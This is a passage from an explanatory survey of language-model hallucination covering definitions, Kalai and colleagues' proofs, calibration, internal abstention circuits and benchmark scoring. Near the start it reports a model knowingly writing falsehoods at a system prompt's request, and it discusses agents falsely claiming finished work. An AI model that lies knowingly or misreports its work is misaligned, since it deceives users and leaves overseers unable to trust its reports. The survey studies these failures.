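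A more recent result makes the contrast with hallucination especially clear. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 did worse on MASK than other recent Claude models. The lower score came from cases in which the system prompt, standing instructions that normally come from the company deploying the model, steered it towards a falsehood. For instance, it wrote that the moon landing was faked and that aliens built the pyramids. In its chain of thought, the working text a model produces before its answer, it identified the claim as false and went along with the request partly because it judged the result "low-harm".

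The card also covers two kinds of hallucination that matter more as models handle files and long tasks. Input hallucination means inventing or materially misrepresenting the contents of files, tool outputs or earlier messages from the user. A false completion claim is a report that a task is finished, successful or verified when it is not. In about 4,100 simulated investigations, Anthropic found less of both, and less sycophancy, in Mythos 5.1 than in its earlier models. However, Mythos 5.1 got worse on lying.

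The moon-landing text also shows a gap in the reference-world definition. The text contains a false claim, so it counts as a hallucination under the formula. But Liu and colleagues also write that hallucination covers only incorrect beliefs about the world, and they exclude cases in which a prompt or training pushes a model to sound more certain than it is. The formula can't exclude these cases because it has no term for belief.

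### Is "bullshit" a better word?

Some philosophers reject the term "hallucination" because a language model perceives nothing and so cannot misperceive. They prefer "bullshit" in the sense of Harry Frankfurt's 1986 essay, which is talk by someone who does not care whether it is true. Fisher (2024), who examines the argument, gives the example of a visiting politician who praises a town's people for making it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether they do. They argue that a model picks probable words, which often form true statements, but that nothing in this process aims at truth, so even its correct answers are bullshit. "Soft" bullshit requires only indifference to truth, while "hard" bullshit also requires an intent to mislead people about the speaker's aims.

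Fisher doubts that even the soft version applies so easily. Wind that makes a "shhh" sound in the trees, she argues, is not indifferent to the truth, because it isn't saying anything. She proposes a definition that doesn't require a mind, under which a system bullshits when it answers a fact-seeking prompt without first assessing whether the answer is true. She argues that models can do this, but that they can avoid it with suitable safeguards. In October 2023 ChatGPT gave her a story about the former prime minister John Major falling into a pond. In November it answered the same prompt by saying that there was no record of such an incident. Fisher thought it seemed to have begun checking its answers, but two replies are weak evidence of that, since sampling alone can produce different answers to the same prompt.

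Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, think that "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit" are metaphors from human psychology and that none helps explain a chatbot's factual errors. Routledge, in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, argues that the rhetoric of bullshit is counterproductive in education and undermines attempts to reduce harm there.

"Bullshit" is too broad a term for measuring errors, because it describes how a model produces all its answers, and a tester needs a word for the wrong ones. It also doesn't fit every falsehood. Mythos 5.1 identified the moon-landing claim as false and wrote it anyway, which is closer to lying.

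### Five hard cases

The definitions give different verdicts on the following cases, and several verdicts depend on what the tester treats as the source.

| Case | Unsupported by the given text | False about the world | Not grounded in prompt or training | False in a stated reference world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A true answer reached by luck | Yes, if there is a text and it is silent | No | Yes | No, if the real world is the reference |
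| A real source cited for something it does not say | Yes, if the source is in the prompt | Yes, as a claim about the source | Yes | Yes, if W includes the source |
| A requested piece of fiction | Yes, read literally | No, since nobody presents it as fact | Yes, read literally | Depends on whether W is the story or real life |
| A description of a file that never arrived | Yes | Yes, if it implies that the model read the file | Yes | Yes, if W includes the record of the conversation |
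| An agent's claim to have finished work it did not do | Yes, if the log of its actions is the source | Yes | Yes, if the log is in the prompt | Yes, though a deliberate lie is disputed |

A lucky guess shows most clearly how a true answer can be ungrounded. If a model guesses a stranger's birthday, it will be right about once in 365 tries, and a test of truth will score that correct guess as knowledge. A test of groundedness should flag it, but the tester would need to know that the date was absent from the training data. Repeating the question may help, because a guess is likely to change.

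A broad definition that covers both false and unsupported statements would also count fiction as hallucination. Maynez and colleagues accept that open-ended writing, such as a story, requires a model to hallucinate in their sense of the word. Adding the condition that the model presents the statement as fact excludes fiction and still covers the other four cases. The definition also includes outdated facts, arithmetic errors and some lies, so a tester who wants to know what to fix has to record the cause of each error separately.

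When an agent falsely reports that it finished its work, it can be hard to tell whether the report is a mistake or a lie. A tester can prove that the report is false from the log of the agent's actions. To tell a mistake from a lie, the tester also needs evidence of what the model would have answered under neutral questioning, or a chain of thought as candid as the one from Mythos 5.1.

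## Why language models make things up with confidence

On 11 May 2025, researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Kalai and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this failure to introduce their explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They prove that pretraining leads to false statements even if the training text contains none. They also argue, without a comparable proof, that false statements survive post-training because the usual tests reward guessing.

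### Writing valid text and recognising it

The proof links a model's errors in writing to its errors in the simpler task of telling valid text from invalid text. It starts with a set of plausible text strings, divided into valid strings V and errors E, where |V| and |E| are the number of strings in each. The training text follows a probability distribution p that gives probability only to valid strings. A base model assigns a probability p̂(x) to each string x, and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to the strings in E.

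Kalai and colleagues then turn the model into a classifier. Half of the classifier's test items come from the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. If the model gives a string a probability above 1/|E|, the classifier labels it valid, and otherwise it labels it an error. The share of wrong labels is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "Is-It-Valid". For any base model,

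err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|, is the gap between how often the model writes strings above the threshold (the set A) and how often those strings occur in the training text.

The factor of 2 comes from the classifier's two kinds of mistake. The first kind is an error string above the threshold. Each one makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is over twice as much. The second kind is a valid string below the threshold. Suppose these make up 30% of the training text, and therefore 15% of the test. If δ is small, the model must also give about 30% of its probability to strings below the threshold. Valid strings can take up very little of that, at most |V|/|E| in total, because each gets at most 1/|E|. The rest goes to errors.

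Kalai and colleagues extend the result to models that answer prompts. For example, a model with no information about a person's birthday might give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. No date exceeds it, so δ is 0 and the classifier labels every date an error. Those labels are wrong for the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 0.5. The lower bound on the model's error rate is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

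### Calibration

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. The term δ is a much weaker check, because it compares the model with the training text at only one threshold. A model that gives every string the same probability passes this check without having learned anything.

A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but it fails the check if the training text usually gives a date. It puts all its probability on a reply that the training text rarely contains, so δ is close to 1 and the bound falls to zero or below. The theorem therefore allows for a model that never errs, but such a model has to differ from its training text in a particular way.

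Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. It minimises the loss, which is the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text. Suppose strings above the threshold make up 60% of the training text but 70% of what the model writes. Multiplying their probabilities by a factor s slightly below 1, then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1, would reduce the loss. The slope of the loss at s = 1 is p̂(A) − p(A), which is 0.1 here, and training can still improve the model until that slope is about zero. This assumes the network is flexible enough to make this adjustment, which is reasonable for a large network.

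OpenAI's 2023 tests of GPT-4 fit the argument. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's confidence closely matched how often it was right, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning.

### Facts that follow no pattern

Base models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns that appear throughout the training text, but birthdays follow no such patterns. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper for general readers, compares the problem to labelling photos of pets. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs, but none can learn to work out a pet's birthday from its photo.

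In the mathematical version, each prompt has one correct answer, picked at random, and no answer gives a clue to another. The model can memorise every answer in its training text but can only guess the others. Its error rate therefore depends on how often it is asked about facts that never appeared in that text. Nobody can count those facts directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate how often they come up from the number of facts that appeared exactly once.

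Suppose a collection of text contains ten statements of people's birthdays. Four are about Albert Einstein, three are about Marie Curie, and three other people get one each. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of facts that appear once divided by the number of statements N, so here it is 3/10. Turing's estimate is that the next statement has about a 30% chance of being about somebody new. The model may reproduce the three rare birthdays perfectly, but they matter here only for estimating how much the text leaves out.

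With a probability of at least 99%, Kalai and colleagues prove, any training method in this setting produces a model for which

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt, and ln is the natural logarithm. The 2 is there because each prompt has two valid replies, the correct answer and "I don't know". The term with N allows for an unlucky sample of training text. If a fifth of birthday statements are singletons, there are 364 wrong dates, N is 100 million and δ is 0, then

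err ≥ 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − 0 ≈ 0.18

A base model in this setting would give a wrong birthday at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method that errs at most about 20% of the time with the same numbers, so the bound is close to the best possible result. It is much weaker when N is small:

| Training statements, N | (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | Lower bound on the error rate |
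|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.329 | None (the formula gives −0.13) |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.08 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.18 |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 0.19 |

The proof guarantees less about a model trained on less text, because a small sample is a less reliable guide to what is missing, but this does not mean the model is safer. The 20% singleton rate is only an example, and the theorem does not predict the error rate of any particular chatbot.

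Training text can include "I don't know", but that does not help much. People who write obituaries normally know when the person was born, and those who don't usually leave the date out. The text therefore contains many confident dates and few admissions of ignorance, and those admissions reflect gaps in the writers' knowledge, not the model's. A model that imitates such text will state a date confidently whether or not it has seen the right one.

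### Patterns that a model fails to learn

Some errors don't involve rare facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it always answered 2 or 3, when the right answer is 1. The task is difficult partly because the model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, not as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and got it right.

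Trigram models, which were dominant in the 1980s and 1990s, show the same problem in a form that allows an exact calculation. They predicted each word from only the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". A trigram model uses only "out of" in both cases, so if the two prompts are equally common, it must get at least half of them wrong. Fixing this takes a better model rather than more training text, whereas a model can only learn a birthday missing from its training text if that text is added.

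Models also repeat falsehoods in their training text, though post-training reduces some of these, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. They also fail at problems that no computer can solve in a reasonable time, such as breaking a secure code.

### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that the standard tests reward guessing. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with any chance of being right scores higher on average by answering. For example, a model that guessed 3,650 unknown birthdays at random would get about ten points, while one that admitted it didn't know would get none.

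"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten influential tests, nine of which mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a judge model grades answers from 1 to 10, but its marking scheme could give "I don't know" a lower grade than a passable answer containing a hallucination.

OpenAI illustrates the effect with two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions. The first three rows below show its results, and the last two show how those results score under different marking schemes.

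| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Points per 100 questions if wrong answers cost nothing | 22 | 24 |
| Points per 100 questions if wrong answers cost one point | −4 | −51 |

The older o4-mini scored higher on accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. When gpt-5-thinking-mini did answer, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini.

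This shows that accuracy scores can hide a large difference in hallucination, but not that they cause hallucination. OpenAI writes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Any influence would have to come through developers, who want high scores and choose training methods that produce them. Developers can choose otherwise, since OpenAI released a model that abstained on half of these questions and scored slightly lower as a result. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model under different marking schemes and compare them. Kalai and colleagues did not run one, and Vempala (2025) calls the work "entirely theoretical" in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the paper.

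### Stating a confidence target

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence target t in their instructions. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only when the model's confidence p is greater than the target t, so the model should answer when p is above t and abstain when it is below. If a model is 60% sure and t = 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point, so answering scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 points on average. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, so answering scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average and the model should abstain. (The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a target of two-thirds.)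 At t = 0, wrong answers carry no penalty, which is ordinary accuracy grading.

Some exams for people already penalise wrong answers, such as India's JEE entrance exam, and the American SAT once did too. Earlier hallucination tests have also used penalties, but mostly without stating them to the model. Kalai and colleagues think the penalty has to be stated, because its size determines whether a model that often guesses scores better than one that often declines to answer. They also want stated penalties added to the tests that developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench, a test of repairing software, because one more specialised hallucination test would have little influence beside all the others that reward guessing.

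The rule works only if the model can estimate how likely its answers are to be right. A model that is 90% confident in answers that are right 60% of the time will answer at t = 0.75 and lose 0.6 points per question on average. The rule also penalizes a wrong birthday as much as a wrong dose of medicine, and it suits short answers better than long ones. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not account for the size of errors, and that its three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" leave out hedged answers and requests for clarification.

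### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and colleagues hold that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could answer the questions those cover, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. It would be a poor chatbot, but it is enough to refute the claim that all language models must hallucinate. Vempala sees no reason post-training could not reduce hallucination "all the way down to zero in principle".

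Models differ widely in how well they abstain when they don't know an answer. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a test in which 57 models had to classify invented species of microbe and could reply "NA" if they did not know one. The share of false answers ranged from 0.5% for gpt-5-nano, a small model, to 92% for llama-3.2-3b-instruct. The full GPT-5 had 2.5%. This fits OpenAI's argument that knowing one's limits can take less ability than knowing the answer. But a model that replied "NA" to everything would get a perfect score on this test, just as one that always replied "No comment" would get a perfect score for truthfulness on TruthfulQA.

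Web search reduces hallucination, but when a search finds nothing useful, grading on accuracy still rewards a guess. Search also does little for errors such as the miscounted Ds, where the model already had all the necessary information.

In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) define "innovation" as the probability that a model produces statements outside its training data. They find that a model that innovates very probably hallucinates, whether or not it is calibrated, and that more training data alone will not stop it. This result rests on two assumptions from an earlier version of the theorem, which Kalai and Vempala published in 2024: true statements are rare among all possible statements, and every statement missing from the training data is equally likely to be true. If only one in a million unseen statements is true, a model that produces a new one will almost certainly be wrong.

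The second assumption is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, since a model can work out the product of 1,241 and 123 without ever having seen it. The result also doesn't rule out abstention, because a model that replies "I don't know" is not innovating if that sentence is in its training data.

A broader claim comes from Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They prove that for any computable language model, some set of correct answers exists that the model fails to reproduce. Their method, called diagonalisation, begins with a list of models and a list of prompts. It then builds a set of correct answers that differs from the first model's answer to the first prompt, the second model's answer to the second prompt, and so on. In this small example, the correct answer is always one more than the number on the diagonal:

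| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 answers | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Model 2 answers | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Model 3 answers | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Correct answer | 5 | 8 | 7 |

Each model gets at least one prompt wrong, even if the lists are infinite. Xu and colleagues strengthen the result by making the correct answer to each prompt differ from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list, so every model fails on infinitely many prompts.

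The proof is sound, but it has little bearing on a chatbot that can abstain. Xu and colleagues allow only one correct output for each prompt, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination whenever the correct output is something else. They also construct the correct answers to defeat the models, which is not how real questions arise. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses similar reasoning to call hallucination "pervasive rather than exceptional", but failing on infinitely many prompts does not mean failing often. A model could fail on every prompt longer than a billion words and never make an error that anyone sees. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves an even stronger version of Xu and colleagues' theorem, but argues that the errors can still be made too rare to matter.

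The main result of *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) is evidence against the claim that hallucination is inevitable, though the paper is sometimes cited in support of it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan imagine an opponent who secretly picks a language, meaning a set of valid strings, from a possibly infinite list of candidates and reveals its strings one at a time. An algorithm has to produce new strings from that language without being told whether its attempts are valid. Mathematicians have known since 1967 that no algorithm can always work out which language the opponent picked, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that an algorithm can reach a point after which everything it produces is valid.

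Avoiding invalid output can reduce variety. Suppose the candidate languages are the whole numbers, the even numbers and the multiples of four, and the opponent has so far revealed 4, 8 and 12. The algorithm can safely produce 16, which is valid in all three languages, but 6 would be invalid if the language is the multiples of four. An algorithm that produces only safe answers may keep to a narrow part of the language. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, prove that for many collections of languages, a broad class of algorithms cannot both avoid invalid strings and cover all the valid ones. This supports the idea that there is a trade-off between avoiding hallucination and achieving breadth. A chatbot can accept less breadth by declining to answer some questions.

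### What happens inside the network

These theorems describe a model as a set of probabilities, without covering how the network computes them. Other researchers look inside the network for the parts that determine whether it answers or abstains.

In March 2025, Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers found internal features (patterns of activity that correspond to a concept) that lead the model to decline questions by default. Familiar names, such as Michael Jordan, activate other features that suppress this default. When the researchers asked about Michael Batkin, a name the model did not recognise, it declined to answer. When they switched on the features for known names, it made up an answer. They suggest that hallucinations can arise naturally in the same way, when a name is familiar enough to suppress the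 default but the model has not learned the fact being asked about.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the same decision in ten smaller post-trained models from five families. They compared answerable questions with three other kinds: questions that have no definite answer, reading questions whose passage lacks the answer, and multi-step questions with a necessary document removed. Just before a model wrote its first token, they calculated a margin by taking its score for the most likely token to begin an answer and subtracting its score for the most likely token to begin an abstention. A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. The sign of the margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

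The margin helps distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. In a random pair with one of each, the answerable question has the higher margin about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But the margin was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 11% to 41% across models.

Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each component of the network to find out which ones produce the margin. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. One training run also pushed every gate to open, and another pushed every gate to close. The components that mattered were those whose gates resisted this pressure, about 5% of the network in the median model. Components that promote answering tended to come earlier in the network than those that promote abstaining, which were often too weak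 to reverse the lean towards an answer.

Strengthening the abstention components by a factor of up to three reduced the rate of unsupported answers from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the rate of needless abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even strengthening them by a factor of 1,000 did not eliminate unsupported answers. Removing the components that supposedly promote answering made the models answer more often, which does not fit the simple picture of two opposing forces. The apparent reason is that those components also help to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

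Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small separate network to read the activity of these components and decide whether the model should answer. It chose correctly 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own margin, and reduced needless abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. The models therefore contained useful information about what they could not answer but did not fully use it.

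One would expect an early push towards answering if training had rewarded guessing, but pretraining alone could also produce it, since most text that raises a question goes on to answer it. Nguyen and colleagues examined finished models and did not compare different marking schemes, so their results cannot show which explanation is right.

Nguyen and colleagues' findings are less relevant to the singleton theorem, which is about base models and facts that exist but are missing from the training text, such as an obscure birthday. They tested post-trained models on questions that nobody could answer from the information given, and did not study wrong answers to answerable questions. Anthropic's result is closer to the theorem, because a person's name can appear thousands of times in the training text while their birthday appears once or never.

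The two studies also describe the default differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default, but recognition of a name overrides this, whereas in the ten smaller models the lean towards answering builds up first. The studies used different models and kinds of question, so both descriptions may be correct.

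## How hallucination is measured

Testers measure hallucination in four main ways. They ask short factual questions that a model has to answer from memory, split long answers into single claims and check each one, ask about things that do not exist, or grade answers to typical user requests. A single model's measured hallucination rate can range from about 1% to over 80%, largely because testers choose different questions, count different errors, and divide by different totals.

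### Short questions answered from memory

OpenAI's SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, each with one short answer. A judge model compares the reply with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. This makes grading easy, but the test is no longer very informative about models that can search the web. GPT-5 with search got 95.1% right, according to Fan and colleagues, and about 3% of SimpleQA's items are faulty, so little room for improvement remains.

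*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test from the company Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in law, health, business, software, science and the humanities. A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed ambiguous ones, and the company tried them on leading models to make sure they were difficult. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. A judge model marks "24.8" correct, "25" partially correct and "28.0" incorrect. The models being tested have no search tool and are instructed to answer only if they are confident.

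If c answers are correct, p are partially correct, i are incorrect and the model abstains a times, then

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

A wrong answer lowers the net score as much as a right answer raises it. Kalai and colleagues use the same penalty for a confidence target of 50%, but Artificial Analysis tells the models only that abstaining is better than being wrong, not by how much. A model that abstained from every question would score 0, which would have ranked it fourth among the 36 models in the first round. The model that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions.

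The main weakness is the choice of questions. The company kept questions that are hard for leading models, so the error rates measure how models behave near the limits of their knowledge and are much higher than a typical user would see.

### How a ranking can flip

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions, and no answer is partially correct.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 45 |
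| Wrong | 40 | 10 |
| Abstained | 10 | 45 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 45% |
| Net score | 50 − 40 = 10 | 45 − 10 = 35 |
| Hallucination rate | 40/50 = 80% | 10/55 = 18% |

Model A is more accurate than model B but does worse on the other two measures. It gets five more questions right but gives 30 more wrong answers, or six for each extra right one. With a penalty of k points per wrong answer, A scores 50 − 40k and B scores 45 − 10k, so A scores higher only when k is below 1/6. Someone who can check every answer in seconds might accept A's extra errors, but a nurse looking up a dose should not.

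The hallucination rate can also mislead, because its denominator shrinks as a model learns. Suppose model B learns 35 of the facts on which it used to abstain. It now gets 80 questions right, abstains on 10 and still gets the same 10 wrong, but its hallucination rate has risen from 18% to 50%. A model that knows very little can also have a low rate. If it gets five questions right, gets five wrong and abstains on 90, its rate is about 5%.

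Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a hallucination rate of 91%, which means that when it failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 91% of the time. The name of the measure is easy to misread, and TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* warned readers that the figure did not mean 91% of the model's answers were false.

Rankings of real models also change with the metric. *Behold Mythos!* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first on net score and accuracy but only 15th on avoiding hallucination when it did not know the answer.

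Artificial Analysis also combines its tests into an overall score to rank models. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of that score, and 1 minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. Of the 15 points available for these two measures, model A would earn 6.0, model B 8.6, and a model that never answered 5.0.

### Scores in late 2026

When the test was new, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, as The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported. By October 2026 some questions had become too easy to separate the leading models, so Artificial Analysis removed them, which cut the set to 3,000 questions. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* says that most models score lower on the new set only because the easy questions are gone. Claude Fable 5.2 nevertheless scores 67 on the new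 set, while Fable 5.1 scored 43 on the older, easier one.

| Model | Question set | Net score | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Original | 4.8 | 36% | about 49% (calculated) |
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum effort | Original | 43 | 67% | about 73% (calculated) |
| GPT-6 Astra | Original | 44 (high effort) | – | 51% (maximum effort) |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort | v1.1 | 67 | 79% | about 57% (calculated) |
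| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort | v1.1 | – | – | 4% |

Subtracting a model's net score from its accuracy gives its wrong answers, which for Fable 5.2 is 79 − 67 = 12 in every 100 questions. Dividing those 12 by the 21 questions it did not get right gives a calculated rate of about 57%, although rounding in the published scores means the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%. Fable 5.2 has the best net score because there are so few questions it cannot answer, but it still guesses wrongly on more than half of them.

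Gemini 4, by contrast, has a hallucination rate of only 4%, so it can give at most four wrong answers in 100 questions, however little it knows. It is not among the top three on net score, and third place scored 64 points, so its accuracy can be at most about two-thirds. On these questions, Gemini 4 is the better choice for someone who mainly wants to avoid false answers, while Fable 5.2 is better for someone who wants the most answers and will check them. A low rate alone is not a good reason to choose a model, since LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has a rate of 8%.

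OpenAI's GPT-6.2 is not in the top three on any of the measures. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its accuracy was four points higher. Both changes reduce the number of wrong answers, and because accuracy rose, the improvement did not come from abstaining on questions the older model could answer.

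Anthropic runs the public AA-Omniscience questions itself, and its net scores differ from those of Artificial Analysis, the testing company. Very little of this difference is explained by models having seen the public questions in training and finding them easier. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found that the average net score was 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, with a correlation of 0.991 between the two.

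Differences in method are a likelier cause. The company tests Fable with a fallback, so another Claude model answers when Fable's safeguards block a question. A developer may also choose a different effort setting, prompt or judge model. The versions differ too, because Anthropic published its figures for Mythos 5.1 in September, before the company removed the easy questions. Chance also affects scores more in a small set. With 600 questions, a net score like Fable 5.2's would have a margin of error of about five points either way, compared with about two and a half with 3,000.

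Comparisons within one developer's report avoid most of these problems. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, which left its net score slightly lower.

### Long answers, one claim at a time

Few people ask a chatbot for the heating value of coke. To grade a biography or an explanation, testers break it into atomic claims, each of which states a single fact. "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes" contains two. FActScore, a test from 2023, applied this method to biographies and used Wikipedia as its reference:

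FActScore = supported claims / all claims in the answer

A model's score is the average over all its answers. Claims missing from Wikipedia count as unsupported, so a model can be penalised for a true statement about an obscure person. The score also favours models that write very little, because a biography with one safe sentence would score 100%.

The test set LongFact therefore adds a measure of length. If an answer has S supported claims and N unsupported ones, and a reader wants K facts, then

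precision = S / (S + N)

recall = S / K, up to a maximum of 1

LongFact combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. With K = 64, an answer with eight supported claims and no unsupported ones gets a precision of 100%, a recall of 12.5% and a combined score of 22%. An answer with 60 supported claims and six unsupported ones gets a combined score of 92%. Whether the second answer should score higher depends on what the reader will do with it, but the tester determines the ranking in advance by choosing K.

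LongFact's checking program, SAFE, checks claims against Google results instead of Wikipedia. A model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, then writes a search query. After reading the results it writes another, and after five searches it decides whether the results support the claim. Fan and colleagues point out that SAFE uses only the short snippets on a results page. It can reject a true claim whose evidence is in a table on page 12 of a report, or accept a false one because a snippet is ambiguous. LongFact's questions have also become easy. Models in the GPT-5 family have a hallucination rate of around 1% on them even without search, because the web covers their topics thoroughly.

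### Things that do not exist

PhantomBench, which Jung and Gonen built from invented terms and names, defines the hallucination rate as the share of replies that do not abstain. The rate depends heavily on how the question is worded. Six small open models gave information about an invented thing in 16.2% of cases when asked whether it existed, and in 33.4% when asked what it meant. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, a much stronger model, failed on 6.3% of questions about whether an invented term existed but on 41.6% of questions about its meaning. Its predecessor, Gemini 3.5 Flash, did slightly better on questions about meaning, failing on 37.0%. These models often have the information needed to identify a term as doubtful, but answer anyway when the question assumes the term is real.

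Larger or specialised models did not reliably hallucinate less. In the Qwen 3 family, models improved with size up to 14 billion parameters, but the largest model, with 32 billion, did worse than the 14-billion model on every type of question. A medical version of Gemma 3 cut the hallucination rate on invented medical terms from 90% to 47%, while a legal version of Mistral raised the rate on invented legal terms from 64% to 90%.

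One weakness of the test is that a model can score well by abstaining too readily. The three models that abstained most on invented things also abstained more than others on common, real ones. Another weakness is that the test counts an abstention as a success even when it contains a falsehood. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstaining replies and found false information in 11. Qwen 3, for instance, replied that it knew of no event called the "Delta Air train crash", then described a train derailment in 2017 that had briefly grounded a Delta plane in Atlanta.

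Jung and Gonen argue that invented things, which nobody would look up, are worth testing because they stand in for rare real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question and data, the abstention rate on invented things correlated at 0.78 with the rate on rare real things, but at only 0.31 with the rate on common ones.

In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models often abstained on made-up artworks and papers but tended to hallucinate about obscure real ones. This is consistent with a correlation between the two abstention rates, which means that models that abstain more in one case tend to abstain more in the other, not that they abstain equally often in both. They suggest that the training text contains a few traces of an obscure painting, enough to make a guess worthwhile. If so, tests with invented subjects understate the risk for obscure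 real ones.

### Everyday requests and professional work

For its system cards since GPT-5, OpenAI has tested models on prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations. A judge model with web access lists the factual claims in each answer and checks them for errors. OpenAI reports the share of claims that are wrong and the share of responses with at least one wrong claim. This method comes closest to measuring the risk to an ordinary user. But outsiders cannot repeat the test because the prompts are private, and the result depends on the mix of topics.

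As models take on longer jobs, testers have begun to check whole documents. In one test of 120 private legal tasks, models read case files and write memos, summaries or contract changes. Artificial Analysis uses one judge model to list possible false statements and a second, more sceptical one to dismiss unfounded accusations. A single material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero, even if the document meets every other requirement. The rule reflects the preferences of human experts, who treated hallucinations as a main reason to reject an otherwise thorough document. But the check compares the work only with the case files, so it does not cover invented court rulings, the most notorious error of legal chatbots.

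### HalluHard

HalluHard, from February 2026, tests models on hard questions that call for long answers in multi-turn conversations. Fan and colleagues wrote or collected 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the questions on research papers come from papers with more than 1,000 citations and half from papers with five to 30. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

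For the three subjects other than programming, the judge works in four steps:

1. A model extracts claims that come with a citation.
2. A planning model searches for the cited source, up to five times, and stops early if it has enough evidence. It can open web pages and PDFs in full, which SAFE cannot.
3. A program picks out the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
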